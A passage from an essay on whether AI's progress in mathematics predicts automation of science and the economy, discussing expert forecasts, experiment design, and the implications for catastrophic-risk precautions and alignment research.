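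The company would have to hold constant both the chips that run its AI researchers and the chips that run their experiments. Otherwise, faster progress might just mean that the teams had run more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research on a constant stock of computing power, but that stock includes only the chips that run AI researchers. The trial should also measure progress with tasks from outside AI research, because a model could improve at the company's own benchmarks without improving at anything else.

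### Existing forecasts

Forecasting questions seldom ask how progress in one field depends on progress in another. The question about Millennium Prize problems on Metaculus concerns mathematics alone. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers both mathematics and medicine, but separately. It gives these median forecasts:

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
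|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

The experts' forecasts for mathematics appear to have been much too cautious. If automating mathematics leads to automating science and the economy, their forecasts for drugs should turn out to be too cautious as well. The drug forecasts for 2027 and 2030 can't show this, because companies must already be testing most of the drugs they will sell by then. The 2040 forecast could, but we won't know the result for many years.

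A quicker measure would be how often AI-designed drugs pass the second phase of clinical trials, which tests whether they work in patients. Some sceptical forecasters in LEAP thought early AI-designed drugs had done well in the first phase but were no better than average in the second. Forecasters could estimate the success rate in 2032 twice, once assuming AI had transformed mathematics by 2028 and once assuming it hadn't. A large difference would show that they expected mathematics and drug development to advance together, though not that they expected one to cause the other.

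The prediction market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet* is cancelled if artificial general intelligence arrives first, so its 19% price was a forecast only for the case where it doesn't. The market's creator used to think that superhuman mathematics would require general intelligence and says that seeing it without general intelligence would be "another big update". On the link to AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey about whether AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion in capabilities.

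### What the answer means for catastrophic risk

If automating mathematics does lead to automating science and the economy, a burst of mathematical results from AI is a warning about every field. AI might soon be much better at dangerous tasks such as designing pathogens, attacking computer networks and building AI systems that people can't control. Companies should then repeat their safety tests in biology and chemistry after each jump in mathematics, even if nothing has visibly changed in those fields yet. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden gains leave less time to put safeguards in place.

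If automating mathematics doesn't lead to automating science and the economy, the early dangers are mainly digital. An attack on a program either works or doesn't, and an attacker can rehearse it on a copy with little effort, so hacking has the features that made mathematics easy to automate. Inventing a new biological weapon would still take materials, manual skill and slow experiments, so AI would probably contribute to that later than to hacking. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who copies a known weapon doesn't need a new discovery. The trial with laboratory novices is also weak evidence about what trained scientists could do with newer models.

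Some defences could also come early. Hilton thinks the advances that superhuman mathematics makes possible would favour defence more than most scientific advances do, and gives software verification as an example. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Hospitals and power companies would have to replace their old programs before they benefited, though, and attackers could use the same AI in the meantime.

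Mathematics could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hilton wrote in 2025 that mathematical AI was already helping with this work, but that philosophical obstacles might remain. AI might prove that a network never gives a certain output for any input in a given range, because a researcher can state that property exactly, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a network to be honest. One commenter on his post asked how people would use a machine that answered any mathematical question for a dollar. Another feared that too few theorists would be ready to use such systems for alignment within two or three years. Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his Fields Medal to direct people into AI safety.

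Suppose governments wrongly conclude that automating mathematics won't lead to automating science and the economy. They ignore AI's progress in mathematics and wait for warning signs in biology. If those signs come six months before the danger, and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA then takes two years to build, it will be 18 months late. If governments make the opposite mistake, they spread money and staff over every field and leave less for computer security, where the danger is closest. They may also restrict laboratory tools that would have led to new medicines. After several years without a disaster, people may stop believing the warnings.

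The two mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 50 if the chain holds, and is useless if the chain fails. It is worth taking if the probability that the chain holds is above 2%, so even someone who thinks the chain probably fails should take it. A precaution that causes a loss of 20 units, perhaps a long pause in training, is worth taking only above 40%. The tests matter most for burdensome precautions like this one. A government that put the probability at 30% would reject the pause, but an observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise its estimate to 63%, which is high enough to justify the pause.

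They would not settle how large the loss might be. In METR's survey, the specialists' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had tripled in speed.
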